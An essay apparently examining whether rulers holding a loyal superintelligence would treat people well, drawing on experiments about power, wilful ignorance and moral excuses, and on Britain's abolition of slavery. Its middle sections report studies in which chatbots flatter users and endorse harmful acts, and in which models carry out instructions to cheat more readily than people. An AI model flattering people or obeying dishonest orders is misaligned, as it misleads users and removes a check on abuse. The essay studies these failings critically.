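Herd starts with the reasons rulers have been cruel. Many feared losing power. A monarch who was overthrown might die under torture along with his family, so he had reason to attack anyone who looked dangerous. Many wanted land or labour that they could get only by taking it from others. Many were also badly informed. Herd's example is the Soviet official in Ryazan who promised Nikita Khrushchev in 1959 that his region would triple its meat production. The region slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that it crippled production in later years, and the official killed himself. Herd thinks error and mismanagement may account for most of the deaths under dictatorships, with far more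 people dying from famine than from deliberate killing.

Nobody could overthrow a ruler who had a loyal superintelligence, machines could make whatever he wanted, and he could learn the truth about anything by asking. How he treated people would then depend entirely on his preferences.

Herd next argues that circumstances shape character more than most people suppose, with competition and danger bringing out the worst in people and safety the best. Most people wish others more good than harm, so an ordinary ruler would start out reasonably well disposed and then have decades or centuries to reflect. The ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. Herd thinks people grow in roughly this way, by hearing criticism when they are safe and have honest advice. Herd also doubts that a ruler would bind himself to his early opinions,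 since doing so would limit his freedom.

Herd estimates a 1–10% risk of a very bad outcome, mostly from sadists and psychopaths, because he expects that no amount of safety would improve them. He also worries that a basically good ruler could make one huge moral mistake, such as denying that conscious AIs matter, and never correct it. Even a 1% risk would be alarming, because the outcome might be permanent.

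Some experiments support the part about fear. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead made students the leaders of groups and told some that they could lose the position. Among these insecure leaders, those who liked giving orders tended to exclude talented members who might replace them, as Nautilus reports. Leaders whose position was safe did not do this. Another experiment gives some support for expecting kindness towards people who have no power. In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Handgraaf and colleagues used a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can retaliate if the offer is too low. Offers fell as the second player's ability to retaliate was weakened, but rose when it was removed completely, because the first player began to feel responsible for the second. The second players did not expect this and preferred to keep what little power they had.

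But the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' games were also secure, since they were anonymous and their followers could do nothing to them, and they still took more as their power grew. Security alone evidently does not make people generous within an hour or two. Herd could reasonably answer that those students wanted money, which a ruler with limitless machines would not need. But his argument would then depend mostly on abundance, which removes only the motives that material goods can satisfy.

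### Comfort and rivalry

One commenter on the debate between Herd and Slepnev doubted that a comfortable ruler would improve. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and the commenter thought most try to improve themselves only when entertainment no longer distracts them. A superintelligence could keep supplying better distractions forever. The commenter imagined a three-year-old with the same power, and thought that a child who was perfectly safe and faced difficulties only when he asked for them would probably not grow up well.

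The same commenter thought Herd was assuming that a ruler with unlimited time would eventually ask to become wiser. If the chance of this were 1 in 10,000 each day, the ruler would have an 84% chance of asking within fifty years. But if he were equally likely each day to ask for something that ended his curiosity, such as a change to his brain that left him permanently content, the wise request would have only a 50% chance of coming first, however long he lived.

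Herd answered that he didn't expect anyone to change their values, and that a ruler who wished people slightly more good than harm could just tell the AI to make life better for them. This position is easier to defend than the claim that secure power improves people, which it largely abandons. The remaining slight-generosity argument works only if the ruler is already good enough when they take power.

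Another commenter pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. Herd agreed that a ruler would worry about this too, but thought this worry far less stressful than the fear of torture. He expected that the easiest way to be popular would be to give people what they wanted. A ruler might find it easier still to punish those who laughed at him, or to have his AI make everybody admire him. Herd thought that admiration forced by an AI would lose much of its appeal.

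It does not seem to have lost its appeal for Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until he died in 2006. He renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun. His people got free gas, electricity and water. But he dismissed about 15,000 health workers in 2004, and in 2005 he ordered hospitals outside the capital to close. Herd could fairly say that Niyazov was neither secure nor well advised, since he blamed opponents for an attempt on his life in 2002 and his ministers didn't dare contradict him. Still, nobody forced him to close the hospitals, and the country could afford them.

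Rivalry would be stronger in a ruling group of several people, who could not simply outrank one another. Herd expects a small group to be safer than one person, because the members' wishes would average out and a single monster would have less influence, provided the AI stopped them fighting for control. Psychologists have little evidence on how such a group would behave. Feenstra and colleagues reviewed research on power and found that most studies look at how powerful people treat those below them, and very few at how they treat one another. If members of the group did fear losing their places, Maner and Mead's results suggest that the more domineering ones would try to get rid of the most able.

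### Advisers who agree

Much of Herd's argument depends on the ruler hearing the truth, but Slepnev thinks a ruler would never accept an AI that second-guessed him. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, and a ruler with a flattering AI might drift into a private world where other people seemed less important or less real.

Power may also make people less interested in what others tell them. In *Power Gets You High*, van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues had pairs of people tell each other inspiring stories. Those with a stronger sense of their own power were more inspired by their own stories than by their partners'. In an earlier study, *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (2008), van Kleef and colleagues had people describe painful experiences face to face. Listeners with a stronger sense of power felt less distress and less compassion. Both findings are correlations, so self-absorbed people may feel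 more powerful in the first place.

Herd accepts that current AI systems flatter people, but he doesn't expect a superintelligence to do it by accident. A system that can outplan everyone has to be very good at telling truth from wishful thinking. So the ruler would have to ask for flattery, and unlike someone who deceives himself without noticing, he would remember having asked.

But an AI could know the truth and still tell a ruler what he wants to hear. It needs accurate beliefs about the enemy to plan a military campaign, but it can plan one without being candid about whether the war is just. Flattery about facts tends to be found out, as when Khrushchev learned about Ryazan because the meat did not arrive. If an AI tells a ruler that he is fair and that his critics are bitter, no shortage will reveal the mistake, and the people who could have told him otherwise will have no way to make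 him listen.

Experiments suggest that existing chatbots flatter people without being asked, and that people often fail to recognise it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (released in 2025 and published in *Science* in 2026), Stanford computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues compared advice from 11 leading models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or harming someone. When given posts from an online forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

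Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with about 2,400 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. After one conversation with a flattering version, people were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends than people who had talked to a non-flattering version. They also rated the flattering advice as better, trusted it more and were more willing to come back for it.

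Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for politics in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the chatbot that agreed and considered it unbiased, but thought the one that challenged them was very biased. Flattery also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

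These results cast doubt on Herd's idea that a ruler would remember asking for flattery. People in the experiments who chose a flatterer thought they were choosing the adviser with better judgement. AI companies can make the same mistake when they train a model on its users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the updated model praised almost anything users said. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. A superintelligence trained on one ruler's approval could learn to flatter that ruler without ever being told to.

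The experiments measured what people said they would do soon afterwards, and they used models that companies have since replaced. They also show that AI can have the opposite effect, since chatbots that disagreed with people made them less sure of themselves. A ruler who wanted correction could have a better critic than any earlier ruler had, available at any hour and not held back by fear of him. But he would have to keep wanting correction after hearing something he hated. Herd admits in a footnote that people distance themselves from those who raise painful questions, and that the same tendency would lead rulers to tell their AI to be sycophantic.

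An AI that insisted on correcting the ruler would solve this problem, but he would no longer fully control it. Somebody would also have to decide which moral views it argued for. As the commenter with the three-year-old observed, an AI could truthfully tell a ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist, and might be persuasive enough to convert him to any of them.

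## How people talk themselves out of costly principles

Flattery can mislead a ruler about his own conduct, but he can also mislead himself. People who give up a costly principle rarely say they wanted the money. More often they decide that the harm was smaller than critics claimed, or that someone else would have done the same. They are rationalising if they reach such a conclusion because it permits what they already want to do, yet believe it is an honest judgement. A founder could believe all his life in sharing his fortune and still conclude, whenever the time came to give it away, that the money would do more good if he kept it invested a little longer.

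### Paying to think well of oneself

Economists explain the need for excuses by supposing that people will make sacrifices to think well of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole (2011), in *Identity, Morals, and Taboos*, built a theory in which people care about what kind of person they are but have to infer it from their past choices, because they may not remember their motives. Someone who gave money to a beggar ten years ago can recall giving it without recalling whether she felt pity or wanted to impress a friend. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* compares such a person to two selves separated in time, one of whom looks back on the other with imperfect memory. If she wants to look back with approval, she has a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching.

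Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2026), in *Moral Narratives and Social Norms*, put this into a formula. In slightly different notation, a person keeps a principle when

a·e + s·d > c.

Here c is what she gives up by keeping the principle, e is the harm to others that it prevents, and a is her moral weight. The second term, which represents self-image, multiplies s, the value she puts on thinking well of herself, by d, how much lower her estimate of her own moral weight would be if she gave in.

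Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner of a drone company has promised never to sell to governments that shoot protesters, and such a government offers her a contract worth 5. The sale would do harm of 100. Half of all owners are decent, with a moral weight of 0.02, and the rest are callous, with a weight of zero. She is decent, and s is 200.

If decent owners refuse such contracts, she would conclude from selling that she is callous. She would lose 2 from the harm to others (0.02 × 100) and 4 from the damage to her self-image (200 × 0.02). The total of 6 is more than the contract is worth, so she refuses.

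Now suppose she comes to believe that the police will mostly use the drones to find missing hikers, so that the expected harm is only 10. Her concern for others now counts for only 0.2 against selling. Decent owners who believed the same thing would also sell, so she could no longer infer from selling which kind of owner she is. She would think of herself as average, with a weight of 0.01, and lose only 2 from her self-image. The total is 2.2, so she sells.

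| What she believes | Concern for others | Self-image | Total | Contract worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is 100 and decent owners refuse | 2 | 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| Harm is 100 but decent owners sell | 2 | 2 | 4 | Sells |
| Harm is 10 and decent owners sell | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | Sells |

In the second case she has no excuse and the harm is as great as in the first, but she sells because decent owners generally do. Bénabou and colleagues point out that either custom, giving in or holding out, can sustain itself. Where decent people generally give in, doing so is less shameful, so they have less reason to hold out.

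Someone who would have sold anyway also has a reason to look for an excuse, because it leaves her better off. If the contract were worth 7, she would come out 1 ahead without an excuse and 4.8 ahead with one, after counting her regrets.

In the earlier model of a ruling group, rulers gave to others only because they cared about them. Self-image adds a second motive, which could make a ruler treat people better than his moral weight alone would imply. It is hard to say how well this motive would hold up against the sums involved. A contract worth 700 would outweigh anything in the table. But an extra billion adds little to the welfare of someone who already has a trillion, so a very rich ruler might lose little by keeping his principles. An excuse could still make him drop them, because it reduces the harm to his self-image from breaking them.

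### Not looking

People can avoid feeling responsible for harm by not finding out about it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested this by having participants choose between taking $6 and $5. In one version, participants knew that taking $6 left a stranger with $1, while taking $5 left the stranger with $5, and 74% of them gave up the extra dollar.

In the other version, participants saw their own payments but not the stranger's. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were the other way round, in which case taking $6 would be best for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked it, and 87% of the others took the $6.

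The experiment was small, with 32 people deciding whether to click, but many researchers have repeated it. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided easily available information, and generous behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information.

Some people will even pay a little to stay ignorant. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025), a review of this research, describes a study in which participants chose between money for themselves and giving a charity the contents of an envelope, which held either a $10 donation or nothing. They could open the envelope before choosing. Slightly under half left it closed when opening it was free. About 30% left it closed when staying ignorant cost them ten cents, and about 70% left it closed when opening it cost ten cents.

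People may also avoid learning the consequences of their choices for reasons other than wanting an excuse, such as inattention or a dislike of hard choices. Exley and Kessler changed the experiment so that the participant's money went to a third person instead, which left participants with nothing to be selfish about. Many still didn't click to see the consequences, and the researchers concluded that self-image explained only 19% to 34% of the avoidance. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) compared the same people's choices with and without the option to remain ignorant. About 61% were generous both times and 19% were selfish both times. Only 17% were generous when they had to see the consequences and selfish when they could avoid seeing them.

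So perhaps one person in six behaves as the theory predicts, at least when the sums are small. The rate also depends on the default. In another experiment in Bénabou and Henkel's review, avoidance almost vanished when participants received the information unless they refused it. An AI designed for someone powerful could apply this by reporting by default on how his decisions affected people. He would then have to order it to stop, which is harder to forget than never having asked.

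### Choosing what counts as fair

People who see the same facts can still disagree about what is fair. In experiments reviewed in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and their co-authors randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. The case was based on a real motorcycle accident, and the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both sides read the same documents and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Then they tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, both paid legal costs and the judge's figure applied.

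When participants knew their role before they read the documents, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. The gap was only about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle, when participants learned their role after reading. The documents and incentives were the same. Participants who already knew their role seem to have interpreted the evidence in their own side's favour as they read. This cost them money, because a more accurate guess would have earned the bonus and avoided the legal costs.

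The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein studied teacher pay negotiations in Pennsylvania and found that unions and school boards named different districts as comparable to their own. The unions tended to pick districts that paid more. A ruling group could also choose its comparisons, judging the income it left to others against the poverty of their grandparents or against its own income.

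Uncertainty also gives people an excuse to act selfishly. In an experiment by Exley, participants were about as cautious with a charity's money as with their own when the two were not in competition. When they had to choose between a risky donation and a sure payment to themselves, they treated the risk as a reason to keep the money. When the donation was sure and their own payment was risky, they minded the risk much less. Each choice looks reasonable alone, so the bias is visible only when the choices are compared. Nobody knows what a permanent basic income would do to a society without work, so a ruler who preferred not to pay for one could easily cite that uncertainty as a reason.

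### Thinking badly of the people harmed

Taking from people feels different when they deserve it. *Conveniently Upset* (2015), by Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, describes a two-player "corruption game". The first player could take some of the second player's tokens, and the second could accept a side payment that enriched him but shrank the total they had to share. The researchers let some first players take more tokens than others, without telling the second players.

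Participants who could take more did so. They were also more likely to believe that the other player had accepted the side payment, even when they could win a prize for guessing correctly. Since the other players didn't know how much they stood to lose, they had no reason to behave worse towards participants who could take more. The opportunity to take more seems to have lowered participants' opinion of the other players.

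This is the least secure of the results on excuses. According to Bénabou and Henkel, later experiments generally did not find that people distort their beliefs about others in this way, so the effect may depend on details of the game. Outside the laboratory, slaveholders and others who profited from people's subjection have often held low opinions of those people, but we can't tell from history alone whether the profit caused the opinion.

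If the effect is real, full automation would extend it to far more people. Bénabou and colleagues list some familiar arguments against helping the poor, including that poor people waste the money and that support traps them in dependency. Wealthy people can now apply such arguments only to the minority who live on benefits. In an economy without jobs, almost everybody outside the ruling group would live on some kind of transfer, so a ruler who despised people for not earning their keep would despise nearly the whole population.

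### Someone else would do it anyway

Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech studied the excuse that refusing makes no difference. In an experiment published in 2020, participants could take money and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money to save it. The mice were healthy surplus laboratory animals. Some participants decided alone, each about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Significantly more people agreed to the killing in the groups. The result held in a second experiment about charitable donations, and the effect grew when participants made the decision again.

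Their reasoning was partly correct. If each of the seven others has an even chance of refusing the money, all seven will refuse only once in 128 times. A participant who takes the money therefore has a 1/128 chance of killing eight mice, which averages a sixteenth of a mouse, while someone who decides alone kills a whole mouse. But if the others each refuse 95% of the time, all seven will refuse 70% of the time, and taking the money kills 5.6 mice on average. The excuse therefore depends on expecting others to take the money, and a group whose members all expect this will make it true by taking the money themselves.

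The drone company's owner could use the same argument. If she thinks a rival is 90% likely to supply the drones if she doesn't, her refusal prevents an expected harm of only 10 instead of 100, the same as if she had persuaded herself about the hikers. AI companies make a similar argument about their competitors.

People also behave more selfishly when deciding with others, even when this argument isn't available to them. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another experiment by Dana and colleagues, in which two people decided together how to treat a third. The third person got the bad deal only if both chose it, so neither could claim that the other would have done it anyway. Each was still much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone. At most, each could think that the result was only half their doing.

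Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested what they call the replacement excuse by comparing situations in which a selfish act would not happen if the participant refused with others in which someone else could do it instead. Participants were more inclined to be selfish when someone else could replace them, but only if there was no social norm that the act was immoral.

*No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* adds that where people don't regard taking bribes as a serious offence, those who take them have less need of an excuse. The two points are compatible if excuses work best for acts that make people uneasy but that society has not agreed to condemn. Many decisions about advanced AI fit that description. There is no settled opinion about an engineer who trains a model that could one day run a police force, as there is about a man who shoots a protester. A norm against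 such work, established before the contracts arrived, might restrain engineers more than an appeal to each one's conscience.

### Giving the order to someone else

People can also feel less responsible for a selfish choice by getting somebody else to make it. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, which Bénabou and Henkel summarise, participants could hire an agent to divide money between themselves and a stranger. They looked for agents with a record of favouring the person who hired them. Strangers received less as a result, and the participants felt less responsible than people who had divided the money themselves.

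Nils Köbis and colleagues extended this research to machines in thirteen experiments published in 2025. In some of them, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves, and about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine that would report for them. Others set a dial that determined how much the machine would favour profit over accuracy, and only 12–16% of them were honest.

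The vagueness of the instruction seems to have mattered more than the use of a machine. Participants who wrote a rule had to spell out the lie, whereas those who turned the dial towards profit could get the machine to lie without telling it to. A ruler might similarly tell an AI to keep the capital quiet at the lowest cost, without ever saying what should happen to people who protested.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for both people and AI models. The human agents often refused to cheat, even when plainly told to. The models complied far more often, and warnings added to the system reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Companies have since replaced those models, so the exact rates are out of date. Soldiers and clerks have always been able to refuse an order, which could embarrass the person who gave it and make it harder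 for that person to think of it as normal. The owner of a perfectly obedient machine would never face such a refusal.

### How an excuse becomes a doctrine

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, an essay that uses racial discrimination as its main case, observes that people can keep up a biased belief, such as an excuse, much more easily when all their peers share it.

Bénabou and colleagues model this with a long chain of people, each of whom can pass an argument on to the next. The decision-makers among them must choose whether to act well when doing so would leave them worse off. The rest are outsiders who don't face this choice. A decision-maker who hears a good excuse repeats it, because it protects his reputation. Outsiders don't need the excuse and don't want others to use it, so they don't pass it on.

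How far the excuse then spreads depends on who talks to whom. If one person in ten comes across it independently, the model's equations give the following results.

| Contacts within a person's own group | Decision-makers who know the excuse | Outsiders who know the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% | 15% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In a completely closed elite, everyone ends up with the excuse for abandoning a principle, although only a tenth of them found it themselves. Outsiders are keen to pass on arguments for behaving well, but they can't reach the decision-makers. The decision-makers also have a reason to prefer one another's company, since their peers are more likely to offer an excuse than a reproach.

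The model probably overstates how much outsiders resist the elite's excuses, since many people repeat the excuses of an elite they admire or hope to join. The model also assumes that everyone who hears an excuse finds it persuasive, and the evidence for that is mixed. When Hillenbrand and Verrina tested an earlier version of the model, arguments against giving protected the image of people who gave nothing, but total giving did not fall.

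Discussion within the group may not correct the error either. In a study by Kogan, Schneider and Weber, teams of six worked on a hard puzzle and received imperfect feedback on their performance. Good news changed their beliefs more than bad news did, and this bias was about as large as in people working alone. When the researchers let members bet on their team's success, the prices were too optimistic and the bias grew stronger. In another experiment, Oprea and Yuksel let pairs of people see each other's estimates of how they had done on an intelligence test. The pessimists raised their estimates towards those of the optimists, who hardly changed theirs. Both studies concern beliefs about ability, and nobody has run an equivalent test on a circle of rulers discussing whether they are just.

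Leaders who have to persuade others may also persuade themselves. Schwardmann and van der Weele told some participants in advance that they would have to convince someone of their own ability. These participants formed a higher opinion of their ability than participants who found out later, which made them more convincing. A founder who argues to investors, recruits and legislators every week that his company must stay in his hands will probably come to believe it, so his sincerity would be weak evidence that the argument is sound.

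Faulty memory also makes costly principles easier to abandon. Participants in one experiment recalled being more generous than they had been, but they remembered accurately when a computer had made the choice for them. A group that forgets why it first adopted an argument may go on to treat it as a principle. The claim that one contract is harmless can grow into a belief that supplying the police is a public service, and members who have built careers on that belief have more to lose by doubting it. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, people can keep investing more in such a belief, and may come to treat even thinking about the alternative as a kind of betrayal. That taboo can protect a convenient doctrine from criticism as well as it protects a good principle from temptation.

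### Good reasons and costly principles

People don't always find an excuse to abandon a principle. In an experiment in Pakistan, between a quarter and a third of men refused to anonymously tick a box thanking the American government, although ticking it would have earned them a bonus worth about a fifth of a day's wage. In Germany, 40% of a group of students would not click on a statement that they supported the destruction of the environment, even though they had an excellent excuse: they understood that the only effect of the click would be to send €15 to a charity for children with cancer. It is debatable whether they were right to refuse, because the charity went without the money.

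Honesty shows a similar pattern. Bénabou and Henkel cite an analysis of 90 experiments in 47 countries in which people could lie about a die roll or a similar event with no risk of being caught. On average, they gave up 38% of the most they could have earned. In a typical version of the game, complete honesty would have cost them about half of that maximum, so they passed up most of what they could have gained by lying.

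Some people have given up much more for their principles. Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer with a wife and three young daughters, refused to fight for Nazi Germany, and a military court had him executed in 1943. He had excuses to comply. His bishop had told him to think of his family and leave the justice of the war to the state, and one farmer's refusal could make no difference to the German army. Someone like him in a ruling group could matter a great deal, but such people seem to be uncommon, since most of his neighbours reported for duty.

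People also drop principles for good reasons, and sometimes they benefit from doing so. In 1930 Albert Einstein urged young men everywhere to refuse military service, but in 1933, after Hitler came to power, he wrote that he would serve if he were Belgian. He was then living on the Belgian coast as a refugee from the Nazis, so he had a personal interest in Belgium's defence. Pacifists accused him of betrayal, but few people now would say he was rationalising, because the danger he saw was real.

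In the model of Bénabou and colleagues, a decent person looks for information because she wants to know whether her sacrifice does any good, while a callous person looks only for an excuse. Both may find the same argument, which makes them hard for observers to tell apart. If strong reasons against a sacrifice are common, having one may even be a good sign, since the decent person had more motive to look for it. If most available reasons are weak, observers will suspect even a person who finds a strong one, and will demand a higher standard of proof.

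### Telling a reason from an excuse

It helps to check whether a person gave the reason before they had an interest in it. The lawsuit experiment supports this, since people judged the same documents more evenly when they didn't yet know which side they were on. In another experiment, by Gneezy and colleagues, participants acted as financial advisers and were offered a commission for recommending one of two investments. They were more likely to recommend it if they learned about the commission before studying the investments rather than afterwards. Those who learned about it beforehand were also more likely to choose that investment for themselves, which suggests that they had come to believe their own advice.

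A founder could therefore write down, before his company is worth much, when he would give up control and what would justify keeping it. But somebody would have to make sure he did so that early. When advisers in a related experiment could choose what to see first, half chose to see the commission, and they then gave more self-serving advice. An honest person can also fail this check. Hitler gave Einstein his reason and his interest at the same time, so a rule that allowed only reasons that predated the interest would have stopped him from learning anything from 1933.

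It also helps to ask whether people without a stake accept the reason. Participants in an experiment by Konow judged the fairness of a division differently when they were dividing money between two other people than when they had just behaved selfishly themselves. But disinterested people may not understand the business, and they lose nothing by being strict with somebody else's money. They may also be hard to find. Employees with shares, politicians with donors and newspapers with a wealthy owner all have some stake in what a ruling group does. Once automation and the concentration of power had gone far enough, everybody would have a stake, because those inside the group would gain from its excuses, while those outside would depend on its goodwill and might be afraid to object.

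Finally, one can ask whether contrary evidence would change the decision. People who want an excuse tend to stop looking once they find one. In a study by Heese and Chen, participants could gather information about whether a profitable choice would hurt someone, and they stopped sooner when the early signs were reassuring. Someone with an honest reason should be able to say beforehand what would prove it wrong. Einstein roughly did this when he wrote that he hoped refusing military service would one day be effective again.

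This check can also improve a decision before anyone makes it. In a further version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and a co-author asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who had not made a list. The participants had no careers or ideology at risk, and an honest list could save them money, so the exercise might help a ruler less.

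When the drone company's owner says that a rival would take the contract if she refused it, she is making a specific claim that others can check. She can put it in writing before she bids, and her board can ask people who will earn nothing from the sale whether they believe it. If the rival then withdraws and she signs anyway, the rival was not her reason. These checks require a record of what she said and someone who can hold her to it. A board can dismiss a chief executive who won't explain herself, but a ruler who needed nobody's consent could refuse to be questioned.

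## Slavery and Soviet rule as tests of principle against interest

The experiments on excuses put only a few dollars at stake. History has harder tests, in which some ruling groups professed principles that would cost them fortunes to follow. Britain gave up a profitable trade in slaves. Slaveholders in the American South, many of whom had once called slavery an evil, came to defend it as a blessing. The Soviet Communist Party capped its members' pay, then quietly removed the cap.

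### Marx and Weber on ideas and interests

Scholars have long disagreed about whether ruling groups act on ideas or interests. In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript from the 1840s, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued that the ideas of the ruling class are the ruling ideas of every age. They said that whoever owns the farms and factories also controls the means of spreading opinions, and that a class that wants power has to present its own interest as everybody's. They accepted that a ruling class's thinkers may fall out with the members who run its businesses, but they expected the quarrel to disappear as soon as it endangered the class.

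The sociologist Max Weber gave ideas a larger role. In an essay translated in *From Max Weber* (1946), he wrote that interests directly govern what people do, but that ideas, like railway switchmen, have often determined the track along which interests push them. He counted spiritual interests as well as material ones. A merchant who believes that God will punish a slave-trading nation sees his own interests differently from one who thinks only of profits.

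If Marx is right, a ruling group can be expected to abandon a principle once it seriously threatens the group's wealth or power. If Weber is right, the group may keep the principle, provided its members' beliefs give them an unusual view of their interests. To tell which happened, one has to know what the group professed, what losses would have followed from keeping to it, and who would have borne them.

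### Britain gives up the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, and the decisive vote in the House of Commons was 283 to 16. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the ban was no great sacrifice. He held that the Caribbean sugar colonies were already in decline, that Britain's new industrialists no longer needed them, and that abolitionists used moral outrage to hide economic motives.

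The historian Seymour Drescher answered in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament attacked it. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, agree and treat Williams's claim of decline as discredited. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. In the thirty-five years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

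Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort against slavery cost Britain 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died in the effort, mostly from disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996.

British politicians and newspapers have used the 1.78% figure to praise the Royal Navy, but the historian Alan Lester objects that they misunderstand it. Naval patrols, diplomacy and court cases account for only 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners for another 0.09%. Most of the rest is money Britons would have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and slave-grown goods. The total is also rough. The items in Kaufmann and Pape's list add up to 1.95%, and match the stated total only if lost exports to West Africa are excluded. These may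 have been excluded because they overlap with supplies to slave traders.

Lester is right that Britain spent far less than 1.78%, but a test of principle against interest should count lost profits. A burglar who reforms acts against his material interest by giving up what he would have stolen, even though nobody owes him admiration for it.

The people who cared most about abolition expected to share the cost. Most of the movement's energy and money came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who could not attend the universities or hold many public offices. A group of 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament in 1789 that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade ended anyway. Many Dissenters thought that God punished nations for their sins, and some saw the loss of the American colonies as a sign that the punishment had begun. This is close to Weber's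 switchman, because a religious belief directed an ordinary interest, fear for one's country, against the slave trade.

But the Dissenters did not run the country. Kaufmann and Pape count only about thirty MPs firmly committed to abolition before 1806. They argue that the aristocrats who controlled Parliament accepted abolition because they needed to look responsive to the public. In 1791–92 nearly a fifth of adult men had signed petitions against the slave trade, more people than had elected the House of Commons. Abolition mostly hurt people overseas, whereas the other popular demand, electoral reform, threatened the aristocrats' own seats.

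Abolition also brought prestige. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Brown argued that defeat in America made the British anxious about their reputation as a free people, and opposing slavery became a way to restore it. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that by 1807 British politicians knew the United States would probably end slave imports the following year and did not want the Americans to get the credit. Moses Nwulia wrote in 1975 that British intervention against slavery was mostly "the humanitarianism of self-interest", and Lester thinks that Kaufmann and Pape reached the same conclusion. That seems a much fairer judgement of the politicians, who gained popularity while slave traders bore the cost, than of the cutlers.

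Britain's commitment to ending the slave trade outlasted the first enthusiasm for it. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan on the naval patrols, which used over 14% of the fleet at their peak. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, while slavers carried roughly two million across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. Britain got no economic benefit from the patrols, and some MPs tried to end them. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor in how MPs voted. Party loyalty probably helped too, since the prime minister, Lord John Russell, threatened to resign if he lost the 1850 vote.

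### Who paid for emancipation

The 1807 law left about 800,000 people enslaved in the colonies, and for decades the government was in no hurry to free them. In the 1820s the slave owners' supporters included the home secretary, Robert Peel, and the foreign secretary, George Canning, according to *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (History of Parliament, 2020). Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, a year after the Reform Act gave the vote to many middle-class Dissenters. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Dissenters then made up 21% of voters, while the slave owners' most reliable supporters in the Commons had fallen from 35–56 in the mid-1820s to 12–19.

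Slave owners received £20 million in compensation, about 5% of a year's national income. The government borrowed £15 million of it from a group of financiers and issued stock for the rest (Anson and Bennett, 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). The freed slaves received nothing, and most had to go on working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years. According to AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans*, the slaves in the British West Indies were worth about £47 million to their owners, and apprenticeship was meant to supply the missing £27 million. On those figures, the unpaid labour of the enslaved was meant to cover 57% of the price of their own freedom. It covered somewhat less because apprenticeship ended early, in 1838.

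Williams's argument works better for 1833 than for 1807. By 1833 sugar production in the British colonies was falling, partly because Parliament had cut off the supply of new slaves. Revolts had also made slaves a riskier investment. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in Jamaica in the Baptist War, which began in December 1831, and the authorities executed more than 300. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, found that MPs were more likely to support abolition if their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. He argues that revolts made slaves less valuable, so owners became more willing to give them up for compensation. This fits Anson and Bennett's records, which trace £3.4 million in stock. The recipients had sold nearly all of it by 1844, which suggests that they wanted to get their money out.

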